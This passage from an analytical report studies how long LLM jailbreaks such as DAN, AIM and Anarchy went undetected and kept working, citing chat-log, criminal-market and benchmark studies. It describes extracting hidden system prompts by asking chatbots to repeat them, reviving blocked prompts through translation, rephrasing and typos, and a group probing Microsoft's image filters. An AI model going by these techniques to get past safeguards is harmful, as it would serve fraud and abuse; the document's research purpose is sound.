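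Zhao and colleagues counted the uses of seven well-known jailbreaks in WildChat. One of them, "Alphabreak", could add evidence to the Anarchy case, since its name is among that family's characteristic words. It appears 356 times, from 72 users. An automatic filter flagged about 38% of the replies as toxic, which the researchers counted as success. They give only totals for the whole period, but the logs contain the time of each use. A successful use before 21 July 2023 would show that the jailbreak worked on an unrelated service before it reached FlowGPT or Reddit.

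The test still wouldn't show how long people had used Anarchy before the Discord post of 3 April, because WildChat opened six days later. It would also have to rely mostly on GPT-3.5, since the GPT-4 service was suspended from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

WildChat's biggest weakness is its size. It recorded about 205,000 internet addresses, while the main chatbots together had hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that one in every thousand uses of a jailbreak went through WildChat, and that people used the jailbreak 500 times before anyone posted it. If each use had the same independent chance of being logged, the probability that WildChat caught none of them is:

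0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

WildChat would have no record of the early use about 60% of the time. Finding nothing there is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak was new when somebody posted it, though even one success dated before the post is strong evidence that the jailbreak was already in use.

A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025 and records the time of each reply to the second, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how waiting for an answer affects chatbot users. But the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which include many of the successful jailbreaks, so an investigator would need access to the full logs.

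## Jailbreaks that stay private

Investigators can search chat logs for early use of a jailbreak only if somebody eventually posted it, because they need the posted text to search with. Other jailbreaks stay in invitation-only chats, paid services or confidential reports from testers to developers. Outsiders have learned about them mainly from researchers who bought access, from the open parts of criminal forums and from a lawsuit.

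### Closed chats and public advertisements

Researchers have published little about what circulates in closed chats. Even the Discord servers that Shen and colleagues studied, where the Anarchy family first appeared, were listed in an open directory. Nobody seems to have published a dated collection of jailbreaks from a group that vets its members.

Telegram, a messaging service that many criminals use, has the same gap. In *DarkGram*, Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2024) monitored 339 public cybercrime channels from February to May 2024. They chose channels with at least 10,000 followers from a catalogue of public ones, so a private group of 30 people could not have entered the sample. The channels dealt in goods such as stolen passwords and pirated software, and the study had no category for jailbreaks.

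But the channels show that sellers can advertise in public and keep the goods private. In 1,852 posts, the seller gave a small sample of stolen account details, or only a description, and sent readers to a bot or another user for the rest. Many sellers also offered proof. The researchers read 1,000 posts containing the word "proof", and 849 had screenshots or videos of successful logins or transactions.

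An advertisement like this for a jailbreak could help to date its first use even if the seller kept the text secret. In the running example, the post appeared on 20 March and the jailbreak was detected on 30 April. Suppose a seller had advertised a jailbreak on 8 March and shown a convincing example of the new model's forbidden answer. If the seller's text later came out and matched the detected one, the minimum exploitation period would rise from 41 days to 53. Without the text, the investigator couldn't tell whether the seller had the same jailbreak or a different one.

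### What criminal services sold in 2023

In 2023 criminals began selling access to chatbots that they said would help with fraud and malicious software. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. Only 25 listings, from 14 services, advertised such a chatbot. The earliest, for CodeGPT, appeared on 12 April 2023.

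The advertisements were unreliable. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, although WormGPT took in $28,325 in less than two months. They obtained nine of the 14 services and found jailbreak prompts in the code of three. Several others ran on models that had no safeguards to bypass.

Lin and colleagues also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users can build a chatbot on top of an existing model by giving it standing instructions. Together, the services and the chatbots supplied 182 jailbreak prompts:

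| Where the researchers found the prompt | Prompts | Could visitors read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of 143 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT | 127 | Yes |
| 54 chatbots on the same sites that hid their instructions | 52 | No |
| Code of three paid services | 3 | Only by obtaining the code |

About 70% of the prompts were therefore publicly visible. Nearly all the prompts came from two public websites, so it doesn't follow that criminals publish 70% of their jailbreaks.

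The researchers recovered the hidden prompts by asking each chatbot to repeat its instructions. When they tested this method on chatbots whose prompts they could already see, it worked 93% of the time. The recovered texts were close to the originals, with an average score of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. An investigator comparing a recovered prompt with public posts should allow for these small errors.

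The 52 hidden prompts are unusual because anyone could use them but only their authors could read them. The jailbreak chatbots on FlowGPT, including those with visible prompts, averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. A jailbreak can evidently be heavily used on a public website without leaving any text for an archive to copy.

They also provide something close to a measured posting lag. Lin and colleagues got harmful answers from these chatbots in September and October 2023, and their study came out in January 2024. If outsiders could first read the prompts when the study came out, the lag was at least two months. It could be as long as ten months, since the earliest hidden prompt dates from March 2023, but there is no evidence that it worked then.

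That calculation fails for prompts that were already public elsewhere, as some probably were. EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, used instructions similar to "Evil Confidant", a prompt listed on JailbreakChat. Captures of JailbreakChat from before EscapeGPT's launch in August 2023 could show whether the seller had copied it. The hidden prompts also shared vocabulary with public jailbreaks, and "dan" was among their ten most characteristic terms. This overlap is weaker evidence of copying, because people writing jailbreaks independently may well use the same words.

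Criminals who paid for a jailbreak didn't get a better one. The three services with jailbreak prompts in their code produced malicious code that compiled in 29%, 11% and 5% of attempts. The chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT averaged 26% and 30%. This comparison favours the chatbots somewhat, because the researchers had kept only those that gave at least one usable answer in an earlier test. Even so, it gives no sign that the sellers had especially powerful private jailbreaks.

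### Criminal forums from 2024 to 2026

Many criminals now avoid jailbreaks by running uncensored models on their own computers. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Developers can make one by training an existing model on harmful examples or by removing the internal signal that leads it to refuse. In tests, models answered about 13% of harmful requests with the signal and 68% without it.

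The same study searched 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users openly explained how to build a local substitute for paid services such as WormGPT. These users gave away methods they might have been expected to sell. The search used the names of uncensored models, so it can't show how common jailbreaks were on the forums.

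Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, followed criminal forums for much longer. They gathered 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to 10 December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots they described as jailbroken or specially trained for crime. Most of the discussion was about getting free access, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that buyers succeeded with these products. When the apparent developers of one well-known product closed it, they admitted that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

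After late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots had become hard to find and seldom lasted more than a week. Discussion moved to well-established jailbreaks for open models, which people can download and run offline. An old jailbreak keeps working on a downloaded copy because the developer can't update it. Members accepted that these models were slower and less capable. In the first half of 2026, members were still looking for ways to jailbreak commercial models, and the methods had become more elaborate.

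This casts some doubt on the idea that criminals hold a large private stock of jailbreaks. If many of them did, forum members would have had less reason to fall back on old jailbreaks for weaker models. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a breakthrough in criminal use of AI would normally have produced a market in tools and services on the forums, and they didn't find one.

The forums in the study are good evidence that most ordinary cybercriminals lack a private stock of jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about the few most capable groups. The forums are open to anyone, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups or members who communicate only in private. Some communities may also have moved to Discord or Telegram. A small group with a working jailbreak and no wish to sell it would not appear in this data.

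The move to offline models can also mislead anyone dating a jailbreak. A forum member may report in 2026 that a 2023 jailbreak "still works" and mean that it works on a downloaded model. That report isn't evidence that anyone has used the jailbreak successfully on a commercial service. A jailbreak used on an offline model also has no detection date in the usual sense, because the developer never sees the conversations.

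### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139 gives dates for a private operation shared within a group, although these dates are Microsoft's allegations. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used access keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group's users allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

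The group built software that sent requests to the image model and reported when Microsoft's filters rejected one. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get around the filters. The case involves both stolen accounts and jailbreaking, which may have started at different times. Three of the seven users in the complaint gained access but don't appear to have made prohibited images, so a dated login wouldn't prove that a jailbreak succeeded.

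*Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the dates of the original filing. The other dates come from the amended complaint.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | The group agrees on its scheme, according to Microsoft |
| 26 July 2024 | Earliest specific date on which Microsoft alleges misuse |
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers that someone is using customers' keys to make prohibited content |
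| September 2024 | Latest month of continuous misuse alleged, before Microsoft replaces the stolen keys |
| December 2024 | Microsoft files its original complaint under seal |
| Mid-January 2025 | The court makes the complaint public |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft files the amended complaint, naming four defendants |

Even a court document may need a second source for its date. The signature page of the amended complaint is dated 27 February 2024, which must be a mistake, because the events the complaint describes hadn't happened yet. The court's stamp is from 2025, as is Microsoft's statement about the filing, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

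These dates don't establish when the misuse began. The minimum exploitation period, counted from 26 July, would be five days if Microsoft discovered the misuse on 31 July and zero if it did so on 26 July. The group had allegedly agreed on the scheme before July, so it may have been making images for weeks by then, but an agreement isn't evidence of successful use. The earliest specific date is also so close to the discovery that it may only mark when Microsoft began to collect evidence.

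Microsoft's own records may not show whether anyone used the method in June. According to the complaint, the service keeps customers' prompts and the resulting content for up to 30 days. On 31 July, the oldest stored prompts would have been from about 1 July. Billing records might go back further, but they wouldn't show whether an image broke the rules.

The group itself may have kept better records. Its relay server logged users' prompts and saved the images to a rented computer in Virginia. If Microsoft or the police obtained those files, they might find the date of the first successful use in them. Copies of the images found elsewhere would be less helpful, because the group's software could replace the data that identified Microsoft's service as their source.

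Anyone could download the image-making program from a web page, and the group kept code in public repositories, including some on GitHub. An investigator could date the code from archived push events and could perhaps date the page from web captures. This would establish when outsiders could get the tool, but not when anyone first used it to defeat Microsoft's filters. The public code didn't include the stolen keys, and Microsoft alleges that the group sold access along with detailed instructions.

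More evidence emerged after Microsoft seized a website that the group used and the court unsealed the case in January 2025. Members then began blaming one another, The Record reported in *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers in the group's channels, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft to accuse others. A lawsuit can evidently reveal information that an archive of public posts would never contain, though in this case only after the misuse had been discovered.

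### Testers who report in confidence

Professional testers also keep jailbreaks private, but they report them to the developer, as they did with most of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study of Anthropic's models. The developer learns of a reported jailbreak soon after the tester first succeeds with it, so the tester's own use adds little to the exploitation period. Other people, however, may have used the jailbreak for longer.

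Suppose a tester succeeds with a jailbreak on 10 March, reports it on 12 March and publishes it on 1 June. The tester's notes show that the jailbreak went undetected for at least two days. The public post can't establish a minimum because it appeared 81 days after detection on 12 March.

The *Malla* study is an example of this delay. Lin and colleagues reported their findings privately to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and to the two websites that hosted the chatbots. They contacted FlowGPT in October 2023 and Poe in November, two to three months before their study came out. Using the publication date as the detection date would overstate the exploitation period by two to three months, at least for the websites.

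### Why some jailbreaks become public

Public jailbreaks aren't a random sample, because somebody chose to post each one. A simple way to describe the choice is that people post a jailbreak when the benefit to them exceeds the cost of losing it sooner:

benefit of posting > value per day × (days it would last in private − days it would last once posted)

Suppose a jailbreak is worth $5 a day to its owner and would last 60 days in private or 10 days once posted. Posting it costs the owner $5 × (60 − 10) = $250, so an owner who values the attention from posting at $100 will keep it private. If the developer will release a new model in 12 days that breaks the jailbreak anyway, posting costs only $5 × (12 − 10) = $10, and the same owner will post it.

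Motive strongly affects which jailbreaks become public. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were curious or having fun, so they had little to lose by posting, while a criminal with paying customers has much more to lose. A bounty pays the finder to tell the developer about a jailbreak and often to keep it private.

Jailbreaks may also become public when they are nearly useless. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals in general sold their scripts and methods, or gave them away once they no longer worked well. Jailbreak sellers have the same incentive. If these sellers do the same, the first public post will often appear shortly before a jailbreak stops working, and the minimum exploitation period will be short even though the true period was long.

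People also have reasons to post valuable jailbreaks. A method that defeats a well-protected model brings more attention than one that defeats a weak model. The finder may also expect someone else to find the same method soon, which reduces the benefit of secrecy. Public jailbreaks probably differ from private ones on average, but it would be wrong to assume that every good jailbreak stays private.

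### Do private jailbreaks last longer?

Private jailbreaks might last longer than public ones because people may choose to keep the most durable ones private, and because posting a jailbreak may shorten its life by showing it to the developer. The Discord users in Shen and colleagues' study who asked others not to share their prompts evidently believed that posting had this effect. Forum members' complaints that the jailbreaks they could find usually stopped working within days fit this belief, but nobody has comparable figures for private jailbreaks.

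The long-lived services from 2023 seem to support the idea. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still accessible, but these included all three with jailbreak prompts in their code. One of the three, CodeGPT, had been on sale for 11 months. A demonstration account for another, XXXGPT, had stayed up on Poe for eight months despite breaking the site's rules. However, the sellers could have changed their prompts whenever one stopped working, so a service may have lasted longer than any jailbreak it used.

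Secrecy protects a jailbreak from only some kinds of detection. The developer's filters can still detect harmful answers, and they have more chances to do so when a paid service uses the jailbreak for many customers. If a private jailbreak resembles a public one, as EscapeGPT's did, a fix for the public version may also block the private one.

The private jailbreaks that researchers find also probably last longer than most. A single-day survey is ten times as likely to catch a jailbreak that lasts 100 days as one that lasts ten, if both are equally visible while they work. Most short-lived private jailbreaks will disappear before anyone looks for them. But the best-hidden ones may last a long time and never enter a study, so it is unclear whether studies overestimate or underestimate how long private jailbreaks last overall.

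The *Malla* data could provide a fairer test. After the researchers' private reports, 87 of the 125 malicious chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT remained available. Comparing the 143 that displayed their prompts with the 55 that hid them would show whether the hidden ones stayed up longer. But a chatbot can stay online long after its jailbreak has stopped working, so someone would also have had to run the same prompts repeatedly on the same model to see how long the jailbreaks worked.

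## How long posted jailbreaks kept working

Anyone can test a posted jailbreak, so researchers know more about how long public jailbreaks last than about how long private ones do. A jailbreak can last in the sense that its post stays online, that people keep posting new versions of it, or that its text keeps getting forbidden answers. Shen and colleagues' figures for 2023 differ a great deal across these three measures.

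The time a jailbreak keeps working can be longer than its exploitation period. The exploitation period ends when the developer notices the jailbreak, but the jailbreak works until the developer blocks it, which may be months later.

### Online for 240 days

One of the study's main findings is that a very effective jailbreak had "persisted online for over 240 days". It was the earliest of five prompts that each got both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, to answer more than 95% of forbidden questions. The 240 days measure how long people could find the text, not how long it worked.

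The prompt probably stopped working before the 240 days were up, at least on GPT-3.5. The researchers collected their last posts on 25 December 2023. If they counted the 240 days to that date, somebody had posted the prompt by 29 April. They later tested their prompts on the 6 November version of GPT-3.5, and those that had worked best on earlier versions got answers to fewer than one question in ten. The prompt would then have stayed online for seven weeks after the release of a version on which it mostly failed. They tested only the March version of GPT-4, so their results don't show how long the prompt worked there.

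Prompt families also have a lifespan, from the first post to the last. The main DAN family, "Basic", gained new versions for 276 days, from 8 January to 11 October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that it stopped spreading because OpenAI kept blocking it. That may be right, but its last post came 26 days before the November version of GPT-3.5, and most prompts still worked on the previous version. OpenAI may have blocked the family on ChatGPT's website first. Users may also have moved on to other kinds of DAN, one of which gained posts until 29 November.

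Five of the 11 largest jailbreak families gained new posts after 6 November. Some of these posts may have been revised versions that got past the new safeguards, and others may have been meant for older models or for another company's chatbot.

### Testing the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

To measure how well jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest families: the earliest, the latest, the one most like the rest of its family, and two at random. They then took 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as fraud, malicious software and hate speech, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions of each kind. They asked every question five times with every prompt:

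11 families × 5 prompts × 13 kinds of request × 30 questions × 5 repeats = 107,250 samples

The result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden questions that a model answers when someone adds a jailbreak prompt. An ASR of 0.685 means the model answered 68.5% of the questions. The researchers counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question. For a question about how to build a network of hijacked computers, a reply that only explained what such a network is didn't count.

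They ran this test on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, and also tried 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families.

| Snapshot | Questions with no jailbreak | Main families, average | Main families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
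| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The jailbreaks' scores barely changed between March and June. By November, the average score for the main families had fallen by 85%, and 39 of the 55 prompts scored below 0.1.

GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the questions without any jailbreak (the first column of results), because the list included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material, which it seldom refused. The average success rate of 0.685 in March therefore overstates what the jailbreaks added. They made far more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the success rate from 0.053 to 0.517.

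In November, the model answered 41.6% of the questions when they were asked alone, but only 10.3% when a main-family jailbreak was attached. A model that had only learned to ignore the jailbreaks would have answered about the same share with and without them.

The March and June columns also don't measure how well jailbreaks were working in those months. One of the 11 families first appears in the data on 16 August 2023, so all five of its test prompts are newer than both snapshots. Their scores show how well the prompts would have worked if someone had written them earlier.

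The smaller jailbreak families worked nearly as well as the large ones in March and June, although people had stopped posting them much sooner. Weak performance therefore explains little of the difference in how long people kept posting them. If a jailbreak's last known post is from May, an investigator can't infer from that date that it stopped working in May.

Three of the 129 prompts from smaller families still scored above 0.8 in November, two of them from Discord and one from FlowGPT. In March, 50 had done so. None of the 55 prompts from the main families passed 0.8 in November, which might suggest that obscure jailbreaks survive longer because the developer is less likely to have seen them. The numbers are too small to support this. If the main families had had the same survival rate of 3 in 129, the chance of finding no survivors among 55 prompts would still have been about 27%:

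(1 − 3/129)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.27

The higher average for the smaller families, 0.162 against 0.103, points the same way but is also a modest difference.

### What the snapshots can date

The test shows that most of these prompts stopped working on GPT-3.5 at some point between the snapshots of 13 June and 6 November, which are 146 days apart. For a prompt that still worked on the first and failed on the second, this sets limits on how long it worked after somebody posted it:

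last success − P ≤ working time after the post ≤ first failure − P

For a prompt posted on 8 January 2023, the date of the earliest DAN in the collection, the minimum is 156 days and the maximum is 302. If the December 2022 post that very probably came first had the same wording, counting from it would raise these to 180 and 326 days.

The minimum and maximum are 146 days apart for prompts posted before 13 June. These snapshots give no useful minimum for a prompt posted later. If it was posted on 1 September and failed on the November snapshot, it worked for between zero and 66 days.

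These limits depend on the prompt's own scores. Individual prompts differed widely from the averages, and some of the 55 never worked well. The 156-day minimum also assumes that the prompt worked from the start. The first snapshot is from 1 March, so success on it doesn't prove success on the ChatGPT of 8 January. Users reported that OpenAI was already cracking down on jailbreaks in January, so a prompt could have failed for a while and then worked again.

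A snapshot also differs from the ChatGPT website. Programmers reach a snapshot through OpenAI's API and get the model much as OpenAI froze it, while visitors to the website get whichever version OpenAI is running that day, with its own standing instructions and possibly extra filters. Shen and colleagues measured the effect of a filter by running the March snapshot's answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. The average ASR fell only from 0.685 to 0.594, but for the best prompt it fell from 0.994 to 0.563. A jailbreak could therefore work almost every time on the snapshot but much less reliably on a website that used such a filter.

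The website may have changed before November. Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security in June, September and November 2023, and that the average length of new jailbreaks peaked in the same three months. People may have written longer prompts because their old ones had stopped working. If so, some jailbreaks failed on the website in September, two months before the snapshot that shows the failure. But longer prompts could have other causes, such as the growth of FlowGPT and its long role-play stories.

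Dated comments could narrow the range. Suppose a reader of the 8 January post showed convincingly that the prompt worked on the website on 20 August, and several others reported refusals from 25 September. The prompt would then have worked there for between 224 and 260 days, a range of 36 days instead of 146.

For some users the jailbreaks kept working after November, because OpenAI left the older snapshots available after it released the new one. A prompt that worked on the June snapshot in June would normally still work on it a year later. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, which covers the same models on its cloud service, gave 27 January 2025 as the retirement date for both the March and June snapshots. A customer who stayed on one of them until then could in principle have used the January 2023 prompt for 750 days after the post, unless Microsoft's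 filters blocked it.

OpenAI says customers can still use a deprecated model until its shutdown date. An investigator testing a jailbreak on an old snapshot has to do so before then. The scheduled retirement dates for the March and June 2023 snapshots have passed, so outsiders probably can't repeat this experiment.

People can keep running a model they have downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on it can keep working. Shen and colleagues' best prompt scored 0.950 on Vicuna, an open model from March 2023, and should score about the same on any unaltered copy today.

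### The text fails but the technique survives

To find out why the prompts failed in November, Shen and colleagues attached harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, to the ones that no longer worked. The November snapshot still refused, so it was evidently reacting to the wording of the jailbreak rather than the request. This also explains why the prompts scored lower than the questions alone. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard against known jailbreaks.

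The November snapshot is evidence about what OpenAI knew as well as about the prompts. OpenAI had very likely seen these texts, or others much like them, by 6 November. It could have seen them long before then, since a company may take months to apply what it knows to a new model.

The safeguard was weak against new wording, as expected of one that recognises wording. The researchers altered the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, asking a language model to rephrase them, and adding random typing errors. The best prompt's score, which had fallen to 0.477, rose to between 0.517 and 0.857, depending on the method. Finding an altered version that beat the original's score took between 1.6 and 3.3 attempts on average.

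The recovery was much smaller across all the prompts. Their average rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, and it usually took seven to ten attempts to improve on the original. Even 0.388 is well below the prompts' 0.671 in June, and slightly below the score for the bare questions with no jailbreak. The much-quoted jump to 0.857 shows what someone could do with a good prompt and repeated attempts, but it doesn't mean that a few typing errors made most jailbreaks work again.

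A jailbreak may therefore have two end dates, one for the exact text that the developer detected and one for its family of similar prompts. A prompt with errors in a tenth of its words is still close to the original by edit distance, so any sensible threshold would put both in the same family, but one could fail on the November snapshot while the other worked. An investigator should give an end date for the exact text, and a separate one for the family if the evidence allows it.

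People kept families of jailbreaks working by revising them. The most prolific user in Shen and colleagues' data refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days in 2023, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. In the tests reported in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the newest version of DAN still worked every time after OpenAI had begun to block the older ones.

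### One jailbreak on two models

A jailbreak can also fail on one model months before it fails on another from the same company. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested a jailbreak called AIM on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AIM, the top-voted prompt on JailbreakChat, is used to make the chatbot play an amoral character with no filters. The researchers attached it to 100 questions that the models weren't supposed to answer and read all the replies themselves.

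| Model | Test | Answered in March 2023 | Answered in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Question alone | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | Question with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Question alone | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Question with AIM | 100% | 96% |

The GPT-3.5 results agree with the snapshot test, which also showed little change between March and June. On GPT-4, AIM's success fell by more than half in the same three months, from 78 answers to 31. This is only one prompt, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

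AIM also shows how far the different lifespans can diverge. One of Shen and colleagues' largest families has "aim" and "niccolo" among its most characteristic words, so it very probably contains this jailbreak. That family gained posts for 271 days, from 11 March to 7 December 2023. By the middle of that period, AIM was failing on GPT-4 more often than not. If AIM followed the other main families, it had failed on GPT-3.5 by November, a month before the family's last post.

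Some of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was there from the beginning. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, the same prompts succeeded 13,603 times on GPT-3.5 and 11,638 times on GPT-4, or 14% fewer. A claim that a jailbreak worked "on ChatGPT" in spring 2023 is therefore hard to use unless it names the model.

### When has a jailbreak stopped working?

With AIM, the June version of GPT-4 still answered 31 of 100 questions, compared with five when the questions were asked alone. Whether that counts as working depends on the user. A seller needs a jailbreak that works nearly every time, but someone with a single question can keep trying. If a jailbreak succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%.

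The same arithmetic shows how easily an investigator can pronounce a jailbreak dead too soon. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A jailbreak that works half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so five straight failures are good evidence against a success rate that high. They are very weak evidence against a success rate of one in ten, because a jailbreak with that rate has a 59% chance of failing all five times. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

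In an experiment reported in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a model answered each jailbreak prompt ten times and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. Most prompts got the same score each time, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single attempt could have made the same prompt look either useless or completely successful. For the same reason, a lone Reddit comment saying that a jailbreak "doesn't work any more" is weak evidence that it has stopped working.

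### Detectors age too

A developer can block a jailbreak without waiting for a new model by putting a detector in front of the current one to stop messages that look like jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in safeguards are often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a company can update a separate detector much more often. A jailbreak may therefore stop working even though the model hasn't changed, and comparing model snapshots wouldn't show it.

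Detectors also go out of date. The miss rate of Piet and colleagues' detector rose to 5.5% in nine months. That rise reflects a changing mix of jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how long jailbreaks last or show whether any particular one still worked on ChatGPT.

The result offers some indirect support for the idea that jailbreak techniques last longer than individual prompts. After nine months without an update, the detector still caught more than 90% of jailbreaks, so most of the later ones must have been quite similar to the early ones. However, the data exaggerate this similarity because most of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from the same 76 JailbreakChat prompts, and some of the "later" jailbreaks were identical to ones the detector had trained on.

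The detector missed far fewer jailbreaks when the researchers retrained it every week, using its own verdicts as the new training labels. It caught 99.7% of them, compared with 95.8% for a version they never updated, with both versions wrongly flagging one harmless message in a thousand. A company that does this could stop most copies of a familiar jailbreak soon after people start using it, but it would have less success with a really new one. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated methods that produce text unlike anything people had posted.

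### Tests in 2025

These results describe the models of 2023 and are not a sound basis for estimating how long a jailbreak lasts now. An investigator would want a test that runs a public jailbreak, collected on a known date, on the same models at regular intervals until it fails.

Gasmi and colleagues designed their monitoring system, PrompTrend, to retest each jailbreak after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. For lack of time, they ran only one round in 2025, so they have a success rate but no data on how long the jailbreaks kept working.

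The overall 2.0% success rate counts every attempt on every model. Gasmi and colleagues also give rates of 11.27% for jailbreaks they rated low-risk and 16.90% for those they rated moderate-risk, based on 22,152 tests, but don't explain why these are so much higher. The reason may be that these rates count each altered prompt once, rather than once per model. They had 312 usable files before removing duplicates, and they altered prompts in 71 ways. 312 × 71 is exactly 22,152, and multiplying that by the nine models gives 199,368, which is exactly the number of runs they report.

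The higher rates therefore probably count an altered prompt as a success if it worked on at least one of the nine models. A 2.0% chance on each model would lead to about that result if the models failed independently:

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

The actual average was about 14%. If this reading is right, roughly one altered prompt in seven worked somewhere, which is more worrying than one in fifty. It also means the tests included duplicates, although the paper describes them as tests of 198 distinct prompts.

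Gasmi and colleagues also compared older and newer models. For OpenAI, the prompts' success rate fell from 1.9% on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.6% on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. For Anthropic, it rose from 0.9% on Claude Haiku and 1.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. All the prompts came from the first five months of 2025, so their writers may have aimed them at the newer models. That could explain part of the increase for Claude, but it wouldn't explain the decrease for OpenAI.

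### Tests in 2026

The leading models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, defined as those with an attack success rate above 0.75 in at least one area of serious misuse. The testers combined building blocks from a pool, either at random or with an expert's guidance. They found no universal jailbreaks for the latest Claude and GPT models, or for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Safeguards were uneven across the other models, so a jailbreak that has stopped working on Claude may keep working for a long time on a competitor's model.

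Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also fail to get past Anthropic's current classifiers, although some may never have worked against them.

These tests compare methods and models, so they don't show when a particular posted jailbreak stopped working. The best clue comes from the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, where members complained after late 2024 that jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots seldom lasted more than a week. That is a large drop from 2023, when many prompts kept working for five months or more. But the one-week figure comes from users' complaints, and people are more likely to complain about a jailbreak that failed quickly than to report one that still works.

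It is also hard to measure the change by comparing published success rates from different years, because researchers define success differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods in common use. Some studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others ask a language model whether the reply answers the question or breaks the developer's rules. Huang and colleagues ran 660 jailbreak attempts on GPT-4o mini and removed the obvious refusals, which left 330 replies. A study that looked only for refusals would have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5, even though some of those replies didn't properly answer the question.

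*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, reports that its developers couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. The models may have changed since, but the original researchers may also have used a more generous definition of success or different settings. Unless a later test uses the same jailbreak text, questions and way of judging the answers, a lower score doesn't show that the jailbreak has weakened.

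A newer model isn't always safer, either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models on two kinds of automated attack. The attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Because these attacks generate new prompts as they run, the study doesn't show that any old prompt started working again, but it does make that possible. The maximum of 302 days for the January 2023 prompt is correct only if that never happened. An investigator has to retest a jailbreak on each new release to be sure it no longer works.

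## Turning a post date into an estimate of undetected use

Once the dates are settled, working out how long a jailbreak went unnoticed takes only subtraction. Most of the effort goes into choosing the dates, in this order:

1. Fix the model and its release date, R.
2. Establish the detection date, D, and how the developer detected the jailbreak.
3. Find the earliest post, P, that matches the text the developer detected.
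4. Check that the posted jailbreak worked on that model.
5. Report a minimum, a maximum and a range of estimates under stated posting lags.

The post comes third because an investigator can't judge a match without the detected text, or test a claim of success without knowing which model it concerns.

### Choosing the dates and checking the post

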